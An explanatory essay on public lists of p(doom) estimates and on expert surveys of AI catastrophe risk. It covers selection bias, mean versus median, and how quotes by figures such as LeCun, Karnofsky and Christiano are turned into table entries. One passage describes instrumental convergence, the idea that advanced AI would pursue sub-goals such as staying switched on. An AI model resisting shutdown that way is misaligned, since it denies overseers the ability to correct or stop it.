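# Public lists of p(doom) figures compared with expert surveys: who is counted, how good the sources are, and what an average means

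## What p(doom) lists and expert surveys are

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, often human extinction. The exact outcome and the period vary by speaker. Campaign groups, Wikipedia's editors and news outlets publish tables of these figures from well-known people. These tables are curated lists, because editors pick the names and look up the figures instead of drawing a sample. An expert survey puts the same questions to as many members as possible of a defined group, such as researchers who published at the main AI conferences. Both kinds of figure appear in the press as what "experts" believe.

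The lists and surveys are evidence about what experts believe, not about how large the risk is. A survey could record experts' opinions perfectly, and those opinions could still be wrong. Even what the lists and surveys show about opinion is hard to determine.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" seems to be a comment that Tim Tyler, a programmer, left in May 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site for people who call themselves rationalists. For more than a decade, rationalists and AI researchers used the term as shorthand. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn about where the technology was heading. That July, the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported in *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) that AI experts had started asking each other "What's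 your p(doom)?" By December the New York Times had called it a "morbid new statistic", a phrase that the data journalist Shendruk (2026) quotes with some impatience in *Stop trusting the extinction math*.

The term p(doom) reached the wider public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in a post where he accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), described an online panic as millions of people found out that AI researchers routinely exchange such estimates. The economist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream".

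The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that the number is a subjective probability. A figure of 20% expresses how strongly someone believes doom will happen, not how often it has happened in comparable cases, since there are none. Bengio told ABC News in 2023 that his figure was around 20%, based on other guesses: a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, better than even odds that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity, and perhaps even odds of holding off the attack.

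Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", which is a fair description of the number, but hunches are still worth collecting for some purposes. AI Impacts, which runs the largest series of surveys of AI researchers, concedes in its *FAQ* that the answers are probably not reliable forecasts. It defends the surveys on the grounds that people used to assume, or say outright, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to relax, but the researchers' rough guesses are enough to show that it is false.

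The "doom" in p(doom) is even less well defined. Axios describes it as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from terrorists with AI-designed weapons to AI systems that escape human control. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, adds that the term can refer to the chance of death within five to ten years, the chance within a couple of centuries, or a conditional probability, the chance of death if somebody first builds superintelligent AI. These probabilities could differ enormously, and a listener can't tell from a percentage alone which one the speaker means.

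### The two best-known lists

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the building of the most powerful AI systems, publishes a *List of p(doom) values* on its website. Each row gives a name, a line on who the person is and a percentage that links to its source, sometimes with a short remark in brackets. In May 2026 the list had 31 rows, of which 22 were people, four were groups from surveys or tournaments, including machine learning researchers, and five were dangers unrelated to AI, included for comparison. Those dangers were one pull of the trigger at Russian roulette, ten pulls, a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumping and a year's risk of a shark attack. The rows run from the highest figure to the lowest, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, just above a single pull of the trigger (one chance in six, or about 17%) and Lina Khan, a former head of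 the US Federal Trade Commission, just below it.

The comparisons help readers grasp the size of a number, and they suit a campaign. PauseAI invites readers to join below the last row, and its founder, Joep Meindertsma, has his own row. To its credit, the group also warns at the top of the page that people define doom differently and often leave out the time horizon. The website's code is public. Anyone can propose a change, according to PauseAI's instructions for contributors, and it goes live automatically once an authorized person accepts it.

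Wikipedia's article on P(doom) has a table that, on 5 December 2026, had 39 entries, all of them individuals, in alphabetical order. Each row has the person's name, the figure, a short description of the person and a reference, which may be a newspaper article, a podcast or a post on X. Most rows also have a photograph, and all but nine had a date. The figures ranged from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to 99.999999%, the upper end of the range for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Footnotes add some details, such as that Hubinger's ">10%" refers to extinction within the next decade. As with most of Wikipedia, readers can edit the table and undo each other's edits. Under the site's rules, editors should cite a source that others can check, but no panel decides who counts as an expert.

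News outlets publish smaller lists. Shendruk's own table has five rows, and Axios ran the figures of Hinton, Elon Musk and Amodei together in a few lines. *P(doom)*, by the programmer Ronacher (2026), shows how people use the larger lists. After Hubinger's remark went viral, Ronacher went to the Wikipedia page and noticed that Amodei's figure was 10–25%. A curated list is a handy place to start when looking up what one well-known person has said, but reading through it to get a sense of what the field thinks is a different use.

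### Asking a defined group

To find out what a group thinks, you have to decide who belongs to it and then reach them, and both steps can go wrong. A head teacher might want to know what parents think of the school lunches. Her target population, the whole group whose opinion she wants to describe, is all the parents. The list of addresses she uses to write to them is called the sampling frame. If she uses the list of families who pay for lunches, she misses the parents who pack sandwiches because they think the lunches are bad. This is selection bias, the error that arises when people's opinions affect their chance of being counted. A better frame, such as the enrolment register, would avoid this.

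Even a survey that invites everyone can mislead if the people who answer differ from those who don't. This kind of selection bias is called non-response bias. Suppose a head teacher emails all 400 parents at a school about its lunches, and 100 are unhappy with them while 300 are content. Half of the unhappy parents reply, but only a tenth of the content ones do, so she gets 50 complaints and 30 positive replies. She concludes that five in eight parents are unhappy, when the true figure is one in four. The error comes from the difference between the two groups' response rates, not from the low overall rate of 20%. If both groups had replied at 20%, 20 of the 80 replies would have been complaints, which matches the true share. With 4,000 parents and the same response rates as before, she would have been wrong by the same amount and probably more confident.

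A survey that invites everyone in the frame deals with the first of these problems, but the second still needs watching. The main example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, whose frame was people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, five conferences and a journal. The researchers collected about 21,800 names, found email addresses for 20,066 and wrote to all of them. They kept the invitation vague about the subject and offered $50 for taking part. They got 2,778 responses, or 15% of the addresses that worked. AI Impacts says the alternatives, judging for itself who is an expert or letting the survey pass from person to person, are less transparent. The frame still differs from "AI experts" in the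 ordinary sense, since it includes a doctoral student with one paper at the right conference but excludes a senior engineer who publishes nothing.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from the "AI-doomer" point of view, and that some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to outdo humans at every task. One refusal makes no real difference in a survey of that size. If many researchers who think as he does stayed away, the replies would overrepresent worried researchers, though AI Impacts believes that few did.

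A forecasting tournament involves far fewer people and requires much more work from each. The approach owes much to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who found that expert pundits are often too vague to hold to account. Harford sums up Tetlock's remedy as tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 forecasters worked through four stages over four months, with incentives for accurate predictions and for written reasons that improved other people's predictions. Some were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions. The others were specialists in the tournament's subjects, which included AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

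The organisers wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether short-run accuracy goes with particular long-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the total as 172 questions, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that events had settled 38 of them by mid-2025. A tournament adds a precise question, a record of the reasons and some evidence of who forecasts well on nearer matters. But it cannot usefully score forecasts of human extinction, which are the ones most people want to hear about. The 169 participants were also people willing to spend months on such questions, so they don't represent a profession in the way that a random sample would.

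### Mean and median

The answers in a list or survey can be summarized by their mean or their median, and the two can differ widely. If five people give 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean (the sum divided by the number of answers) is 21.6%, while the median (the middle answer when they are put in order) is 5%. Four of the five people gave a figure less than half the mean. If the most worried person changed their answer from 90% to 20%, the mean would fall to 7.6% and the median would stay at 5%.

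Most estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are low and some are very high. Because nobody can answer below zero, no very low answers can offset the very high ones. One question in the 2023 ESPAI was about the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, both correct summaries of the same 1,321 replies. The median is the middle respondent's answer and doesn't show how alarmed some of the others are. The mean reflects their answers, but a fairly small number of high ones pull it well above what most respondents said.

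The trade news site IT Brew (2024) reported that the experts' "average estimate" of the risk that progress in AI will wipe out humanity was 5%. That figure is the median, which can loosely be called an average, but most readers will take "average" to be the mean, which was more than three times as high. IT Brew also left out the survey's mention of disempowerment.

The wording of a question can matter even more than the arithmetic. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on another survey, which asked researchers "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. About 3% named existential risk. That 3% is a share of people, while the median of 5% is a probability, so the similar figures don't show agreement, and either could change a great deal without the other changing. Dates matter as well. The XPT's forecasters made their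 last updates on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the 2023 ESPAI went out a year after that, and Hubinger gave his figure in September 2026. All of these can appear in the same week's news as what experts think. A reader told that experts put the risk at X therefore needs to know which experts were asked, what the question was, and when they answered it.

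## Who gets onto a list and who is left out

Survey researchers decide whom to ask, but nobody does this for a curated list, which grows as well-known people state figures in public and editors copy them down. To appear in Wikipedia's table, a person has to form an estimate, state it (unprompted or when asked) somewhere an editor can cite, be well known enough to include, and be noticed by an editor. Some people drop out at each step, and how worried they are may affect whether they do.

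### From an opinion to a row

Many people who work on AI have never estimated the probability of catastrophe. Those who have are probably more worried than average, because people tend to work out the odds of things that bother them. The 2023 ESPAI gives some support for this. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, while those who had thought about it little gave 5%. They warn that worry may lead people to think about the subject, rather than the other way around. In either case, the estimates available to a list lean high.

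Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar pattern among 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. The least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. For example, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Someone who hasn't met the standard arguments is unlikely to have a considered p(doom). The survey is weak evidence, though. Only 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship, which would make concern and familiarity correlate in the results.

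People who have a figure in mind may be left off a list because the subject never comes up. Dario Amodei's 25% is on record because an Axios interviewer asked him for a probability at a conference in September 2025, as Windows Central reported. Interviewers have more reason to ask people who already talk about the danger. Hubinger volunteered his figure in a reply to Coxon's resignation post. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible has less reason to join a conversation like that, although a few sceptics, such as Marc Andreessen (0%), have given figures.

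The number then has to appear somewhere that other people can check. This excludes private remarks and anonymous survey answers, which rules out nearly all of the 2,778 people who answered the ESPAI. If employees speak more freely in private than in public, this filter removes some of the most worried people, and the figures on the list come out too low.

Fame does more than method to get someone onto a list. Bates calculated a risk of about 1.6% from out-of-control AI in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a prize contest, but is on neither Wikipedia's list nor PauseAI's, while the live streamer Destiny has a row at 5%. An alarming remark can also bring someone the fame that gets them listed. Hubinger had no row in a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's table, and got one after his remark made the news. Low figures sometimes reach the public through coverage of high ones. Yann LeCun's figure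 of under 0.01% comes from a TechRadar article whose headline is about another researcher's prediction that AI will end humanity. A zero from a famous investor is quotable too, so the press may favour both extremes over the middle. That would still push a list's mean upwards, because 0% is only a few points below what most researchers say and 90% is far above it.

Finally, an editor has to notice the statement, which is largely a matter of luck. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience in Oxford in May 2026 that AI had a "non-zero chance" of killing everyone, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have rows at ">0%" for saying much the same thing, but Clark has none. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist in Toronto, gave a figure of 85% in April 2025 and still had no row eleven months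 later. Wikipedia's editors have added nine people since March, including Duvenaud. Four of the nine have figures dated within seven weeks of Coxon's resignation, when the subject was widely covered in the news. Those figures were under 1%, 5–50%, over 10% and 50%, so the people added from that period weren't only the most alarmed.

### Who is in Wikipedia's table

The table of 5 December 2026 breaks down roughly as follows. Some people would fit in two categories, such as Hassabis, who is both a scientist and a chief executive.

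| Occupation | Rows |
|---|---|
| AI and AI safety researchers | 17 |
| Technology executives, founders and investors | 9 |
| Other computer scientists and software engineers | 3 |
| Journalists | 2 |
| Philosophers | 2 |
| Bloggers and newsletter writers | 2 |
| Podcast host | 1 |
| Live streamer | 1 |
| Former head of a grant-making foundation | 1 |
| Former government official | 1 |

The 17 AI researchers make up less than half of the table, and most of them work mainly on safety. LeCun is the only one with a figure below 5%. The median in the ESPAI was 5%, so at least half of the researchers who answered that question gave 5% or less. The people on the list were answering various questions of their own, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

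Lina Khan is the only woman on the list, which also includes 37 men and a software developer who goes by the name 15. About two thirds of the people work in the United States and most of the rest in Britain or Canada. Nobody on the list works at a Chinese company or university. A list with more researchers from Asia might have more high figures, because Grace and colleagues found a median of 10% among survey respondents who took their first degree in Asia, against 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe.

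Seventeen of the figures come from newspapers, magazines and news sites, 15 from podcasts and videos, four from posts on X, and three from a blog, newsletter or forum. None comes from an academic paper. Many of the figures come from a handful of journalists and hosts who often ask people for their p(doom), and one Fast Company article from July 2023 is the cited source for six rows.

Four more figures (Vitalik Buterin's 12%, Destiny's 5%, and 85% from both Andrew Critch and Duvenaud) come from Doom Debates, a show whose host, Liron Shapira, has a regular segment called "What's Your P(Doom)". Emad Mostaque also gave his 50% there, according to the podcast directory Rephonic, although Wikipedia's editors cite his post on X. One of the show's stated aims is to raise awareness of imminent extinction risk from superintelligent AI. That probably affects who agrees to appear, but nobody has measured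 the effect, and two of the four figures are fairly low.

Most guests on Doom Debates, which had 167 episodes by June 2026, are missing from the table. They include Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build human-level AI even faster, and Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate who came on the show as an optimist. The table also omits Liam Robins, who moved from about 3% to 8% during a conversation with Shapira, and Shapira himself, who puts the risk at about 50%.

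### PauseAI's mixture of rows

PauseAI's list has 22 people, and 18 of them are also in Wikipedia's table, so the two lists are hardly independent evidence. The other four are Meindertsma, the blogger Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Khan is again the only woman. The lists also affect what people say. For example, one of the two sources for Roman Yampolskiy's figure on Wikipedia is a post in which he gave his number alongside a link to PauseAI's page.

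PauseAI gives no rule for who qualifies. A survey of more than a thousand machine learning researchers gets one row, the same as Meindertsma alone or a gunshot wound to the chest, which is included for comparison. An earlier version of the page had 19 people, the same four groups and no comparisons with other dangers, and was sorted from the lowest figure to the highest. It began with LeCun and the superforecasters, while the current version begins with Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky. PauseAI has since added three people and dropped none, so the people listed are mostly the same, but the reversed order gives a very different impression.

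One advantage of mixing named people and groups on PauseAI's list is that readers can compare them. Of the 22 people, 19 rank above the row for machine learning researchers, even though that row uses the survey's mean, which is much higher than its median. Twelve rank above the row for 44 AI safety researchers who answered a 2021 survey, and 10 rank below it. As a group, the named people's figures look similar to those of safety researchers and not much like those of the wider field.

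Other lists are no clearer about who qualifies. Leiss and Smith, in *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, sort people by whether they think outside controls on AI can work, and flag those who lead or co-founded frontier AI companies. The flag is a useful warning about motives, but Leiss and Smith don't say how they chose the names. Shendruk lists only five people, under the heading "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)". Two of the five are above 80%, compared with seven of the 39 on Wikipedia. Shendruk thinks the numbers are worthless, so must have chosen striking figures because they make a better table, not to frighten anybody.

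Researchers also use these lists. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) built illustrative scenarios of extinction risk to match estimates from PauseAI's page, and they call the people listed there experts. The numbers used in their economic model therefore depended on who was included on a campaign website.

### How much selection can move an average

A little algebra shows how much damage these filters can do. Let x be a person's p(doom) and w(x) the chance that someone with that opinion ends up on the list. If the list is long enough, its mean tends to

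E[x·w(x)] / E[w(x)]

where E stands for the average over everyone in the field. If w(x) is the same for all opinions, it cancels, and the list's mean matches the field's. Otherwise the error equals the covariance between x and w(x) divided by the average of w(x). (Covariance measures how far two things rise and fall together.) As with the school lunches, adding more people wouldn't shrink the error.

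Suppose a field has 10,000 people, of whom 45% put the risk at 1%, 35% at 10%, 15% at 30% and 5% at 90%. Suppose also that the more worried people are more likely to appear on a public list. Compared with someone who says 1%, a person who says 10% is twice as likely to be listed, one who says 30% is four times as likely, and one who says 90% is 20 times as likely.

| Opinion | People in the field | Chance of a row | People on the list |
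|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,500 | 1% | 45 |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 70 |
| 30% | 1,500 | 4% | 60 |
| 90% | 500 | 20% | 100 |

The field's mean is 13% and its median is 10%, while the list of 275 people has a mean of 42% and a median of 30%. People at 90% make up a twentieth of the field but more than a third of the list. These differences exist even though everyone answered honestly, and every row could have a perfect source. Using the median doesn't correct the problem, because it protects against a few extreme answers, and here the filters on who gets onto the list have changed which person is in the middle.

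A moderate advantage at each filter could produce a twentyfold advantage overall, because the effects multiply. If people with a p(doom) of 90% are 1.8 times as likely as people at 1% to get through each of the five filters, they are about 19 times as likely to appear on the list.

The weights are made up, and different ones can reverse the result. Suppose worried people keep quiet, so that those at 30% are half as likely as the calmer ones to be listed and those at 90% a quarter as likely. The same field would then produce a list with a mean of about 8% and a median of 1%. Nobody has measured w(x) for Wikipedia's table or PauseAI's, so nobody can correct them by giving under-represented opinions more weight. The counts above suggest that the lists lean high, but they don't show by how much.

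### People who won't give a number

Some people are missing from the lists because they think the question has no good answer. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to reason from a model that both sides trust. Scientists can do this for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to large ones, but technology and politics don't follow laws that allow this. The third is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

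Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's good track record is weak evidence of good judgement about very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters. One always states the true probability of an event. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so might say 1% when the truth is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point, so their scores would be almost identical. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and around a trillion under the Brier score, both standard ways of scoring forecasts.

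Those numbers are so large because the floor, ε, is small (0.01 here). The average gap between the two forecasters' logarithmic scores is on the order of ε², while the random scatter in the scores hardly depends on ε, so telling the forecasters apart takes about 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. With the Brier score, the gap is on the order of ε³, and the number rises to about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. A good record on elections or wars is therefore almost no evidence about whether someone exaggerates very small risks.

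Shapira replied on his show, Doom Debates. The notes to the episode, *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), attribute the essay to a misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology, which treats a probability as a degree of belief. On that view, anyone can have a probability for something that has never happened. This is true, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept it. They object that these particular probabilities are too unreliable to justify restrictions on other people.

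Aryeh Englander, a reader, made a better reply in the comments under the essay. Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary. This is a fair objection to their policy advice, but it doesn't refute their case against the numbers.

People who find this objection convincing won't give a figure, so the lists leave them out. Narayanan and Kapoor are on neither list. They hint at their own view when they discuss Khan, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They write that this is about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies that they would expect an optimist's figure to be around 0.015%. If most people who refuse are like them, leaving them out makes the lists skew high. But worried people refuse too. Isaac King's essay against the term,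 for instance, addresses its appeal to people who are trying to reduce the risk. No survey seems to have measured how many people refuse or how worried they are.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that a high p(doom) has become a way to show "identity and commitment to the cause" among people who work on AI safety. Others have suggested that giving any figure marks the speaker as someone who takes the subject seriously. Both ideas are plausible, but they would have different effects. If only insiders give figures, that is a selection effect, which the formula above covers. If insiders also raise their figures to fit in, the numbers are wrong before an editor sees them, and better sampling wouldn't help unless the answers were anonymous. The essay offers no data on either idea.

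The same goes for its other suggestions about selection: that people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that worry about AI draws people into forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but leave this aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That may be reasonable in an argument about policy, but overestimates and underestimates matter equally when working out what experts believe.

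### The uninterested and the silent

Researchers who never think about extinction are the best documented of the groups missing from the lists. The ESPAI reached some of them because it asked for an estimate even from people who had not already formed an opinion. The median among those who had given the matter little thought was still 5%, so adding more of them to the lists would probably lower the typical figure, but not to zero.

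If only people who have spent years on AI risk count as experts, most of the experts will be people who once thought the subject deserved years of work. Someone who studied it for two weeks, found the arguments weak and went back to computer vision is left out. That person's estimate may be less reliable for the lack of study, though good judgement may also be why they stopped.

The evidence about worried employees who keep quiet is thinner and points the other way. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose their words in the press to sound sensible. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post and Hubinger's reply that he was right. Both men were in a position to know, but they are only two people from one company, and Coxon was arguing for alarm. Their testimony is good evidence that some insiders hold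 back, but it can't show how many do or what p(doom) figures they would give if they spoke openly.

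## How a remark becomes a number in a table

Even people who speak openly about the risk rarely state it as the single percentage a table needs. They compare the risk with that from asteroids, give wide ranges, or give separate probabilities for separate disasters. An editor or journalist then has to decide which number to write down. How much of the person's view is lost depends partly on how far the cited source is from what they originally said.

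### Better and worse sources

The best source is an essay in which the person explains what they mean by doom, over what period and on what assumptions. A recorded interview comes next, because it preserves the question along with the answer, although few people define their terms in conversation. A post on X is also in the person's own words, but it is short and usually leaves out the reasoning. News reports come last, especially those based on an interview that somebody else conducted. The reader then gets only a few sentences the journalist chose from a long conversation, under a headline someone else wrote to attract attention.

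The 39 rows in Wikipedia's table of 5 December 2026 divide as follows, counting each row by the best source it cites.

| Best source cited | Rows |
|---|---|
| Essay, newsletter or written answers by the person | 4 |
| Recording or transcript | 15 |
| Post on X by the person | 5 |
| News report | 15 |

The rows for Paul Christiano and Roman Yampolskiy cite both a news story and the person's own writing, so each counts under the better source.

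The ranking is only a rough guide. The software developer 15 wrote on X that the chance of humans being extinct by 2100 because of AI was under 1%, which specifies an outcome and a deadline. Emad Mostaque's post specifies neither. News reports also vary. ABC News interviewed Yoshua Bengio directly and printed the steps of his calculation, while Wikipedia gives two dates for the Fast Company article behind six of its rows. The reference and Jan Leike's row give 12 July 2023, but the rows for Grady Booch and Dan Hendrycks give 7 December. An aggregator's summary, Best of AI's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric* (2023), also gives 7 December, so somebody probably swapped the day and the month.

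A good source doesn't guarantee a correct row either. A June 2025 copy of Wikipedia's table cited the ABC article for Bengio's figure of 50%, while the current table cites the same article for 20%. The 20% is right, and the 50% was only one of the guesses that went into it.

Only 13 of the 39 rows have a footnote, and most people who copy a figure omit its footnote.

### Words turned into numbers

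Wikipedia's row for Yann LeCun gives "<0.01%", with the footnote "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". It cites TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, an April 2024 article that gives both the percentage and the asteroid comparison without quoting LeCun on either, and ends by pointing readers to a list of other people's figures. A month earlier, Thomas had given LeCun "less than 0.01 per cent" in *Are we ready for P(doom)?*, published in The Spectator, and explained that he had taken his figures from PauseAI's website. LeCun's row on PauseAI's list includes the remark "less likely than an asteroid". TechRadar's writer may well have used the same list, in which case the original source of Wikipedia's figure is a campaign group's website.

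If LeCun made only the asteroid comparison, 0.01% is a loose estimate of what he meant. An impact like the one that killed off the dinosaurs happens perhaps once in 100 million years, so the chance of one in any century is about one in a million, or 0.0001%, a hundred times lower than the figure in the table. The entry is still true because of the "<" sign, but anyone who charts or averages it will probably use 0.01%.

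LeCun has since made a different comparison. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports his view that any guess is wild, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Many people would put the chance of nuclear war this century well above 0.01%, so this remark is consistent with a much higher p(doom) than his earlier one. That doesn't mean he has become more worried, since he may just have thought of a different disaster to compare it with.

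Grady Booch's "c. 0%" is a fairer conversion, because rounding his answer to zero loses little except the humour. Booch, a software engineer, compared the risk to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move to a corner and suffocate him. A room of 30 cubic metres contains about 1.5 × 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. If each is equally likely to be anywhere in the room, the chance that they are all in one particular eighth of it is (1/8) raised to that power, which is a decimal point followed by more than a hundred trillion trillion zeros. Nobody has the evidence to give a claim about future technology such a tiny probability, and Booch was presumably mocking the question instead of answering it.

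Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis are both listed at ">0%", which is true of every probability except zero and would also be correct for LeCun and Yampolskiy, at opposite ends of the table. The footnotes give the original words, "Big enough to take seriously" for Altman and "Worth researching really carefully" for Hassabis. Few people would say either about a one-in-a-billion risk, so these remarks rule out more probabilities than ">0%" does.

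Altman's row was worse in June 2025, when it listed ">50%" and cited a 2016 CNN article about Elon Musk's plans for a robot that does housework. The article quoted Altman as telling a tech forum the previous autumn that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". An editor seems to have read "most likely" as "more likely than not" and entered the lowest figure that fits. Somebody later replaced that entry with one based on Altman's remark from a 2025 interview. A reader comparing the two versions would think he had become far less worried, although he gave neither number.

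Musk took his number from Hinton. TechRadar quotes Musk as saying, "I probably agree with Geoff Hinton that it's about 10% or 20%". Wikipedia's table lists 10–20% for Hinton and about 10–20% for Musk, so the two appear to have reached the same conclusion independently. Axios reports that Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", but Hinton's row in the table leaves this out.

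### Karnofsky's range

Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, is listed at "10–90%". The reference is his August 2022 post about a "nearcast", his term for asking what would happen if someone built transformative AI very soon, in a world much like today's. In the passage quoted in the footnote, Karnofsky writes that even this easier version of the question is far from easy. He adds that he doesn't have much sympathy for anyone who is highly confident about whether an AI takeover would happen, meaning anyone who puts the chance below 10% or above 90%.

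Karnofsky was criticizing other people's confidence. His own probability could have been 15% or 85%, just as a doctor who says it would be foolish to be more than 90% sure of either diagnosis could favor either one. Either figure would have been for a takeover in one particular scenario.

Jan Leike's row has the same range, which Fast Company reported as his p(doom). Scott Aaronson's range of 5–50% means something different from both, since according to his footnote the answer depends on the definition of doom. The three entries look alike in the table, and readers would have to open the footnotes to know to treat them differently.

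Other lists give Karnofsky 50%. PauseAI's did by March 2024, when Thomas copied it for The Spectator. The June 2025 version of Wikipedia's table also gave 50%, citing Thomas's article. That September, Grey and Segerie (2025) printed the same figure in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, and credited their list to Wikipedia, PauseAI and Field's survey. A reader who checked the textbook against Wikipedia, and Wikipedia against The Spectator, would have found agreement each time, because the number in all three came from PauseAI.

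Karnofsky may have said 50% on another occasion, or somebody may have averaged 10% and 90%, the limits he set for other people, and recorded the result as his own opinion.

### Fridman's 10%

Wikipedia lists the podcaster Lex Fridman at 10%, citing his June 2025 interview with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman calls p(doom) a "ridiculous concept", defines it as the probability that superhuman AI destroys human civilization, and puts his own at about 10%. He then asks for Pichai's, and Pichai doesn't give a number. Wikipedia therefore credits the right person, but a forum post promoting a search tool for 392 podcast episodes attributes an estimate of about 10% to Pichai. The mistake probably comes from this interview, where the number appears under a title with Pichai's name in it.

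Pichai's real answer would be hard to fit into a table because it involved two different risks. He called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", but he was optimistic about the outcome once people respond to it. He argued that the risk is partly self-correcting, because if p(doom) became high enough, all of humanity would unite to bring it down.

Windows Central's headline, which begins *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom*, says that this probability is pretty high and that Pichai is banking on humanity to rally. The headline applies his words about the underlying risk to the final outcome, about which he was optimistic. The article's quotation, taken from Axios, has Pichai say that he is optimistic, "but" that the underlying risk is pretty high. In the transcript, he says the risk is pretty high, "but" that he has a lot of faith in humanity to rise to the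 occasion. Moving the "but" makes the quotation end on the danger instead of on his reason for hope.

### Christiano's many answers

In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, published an essay that broke his p(doom) into separate estimates, as critics of p(doom) ask people to do. He wrote it because people kept asking him for the probability of a really bad outcome, and the answer depends on which version of the question they mean. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a forum post that collects diagrams of his estimates, reprints part of the breakdown. These were the main figures.

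| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Takeover by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| Takeover later on, by smarter AI that those systems build | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano used "powerful AI" to mean AI that could make human labour obsolete, and "most humans" to mean more than half. The 15% and 7% add up to the 22% for takeover, but the other outcomes overlap. He wrote in the comments that almost all the risk of takeover falls within the first ten years. Subtracting 22% from his highest figure, 46%, therefore leaves roughly 24 percentage points, more than half of that figure, for futures that go irreversibly wrong without an AI takeover.

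He also told readers not to rely on these numbers. He gave them "0.5 significant figures" and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% the next. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his day job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that one.

Wikipedia's table lists 50% for Christiano. One of the entry's two references is a May 2023 story in The Independent headlined "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". But he had left OpenAI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he worked there from 2017 to 2021 and led its alignment research. He did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. OpenAI later used this method to train ChatGPT, which is presumably why the headline calls him its creator.

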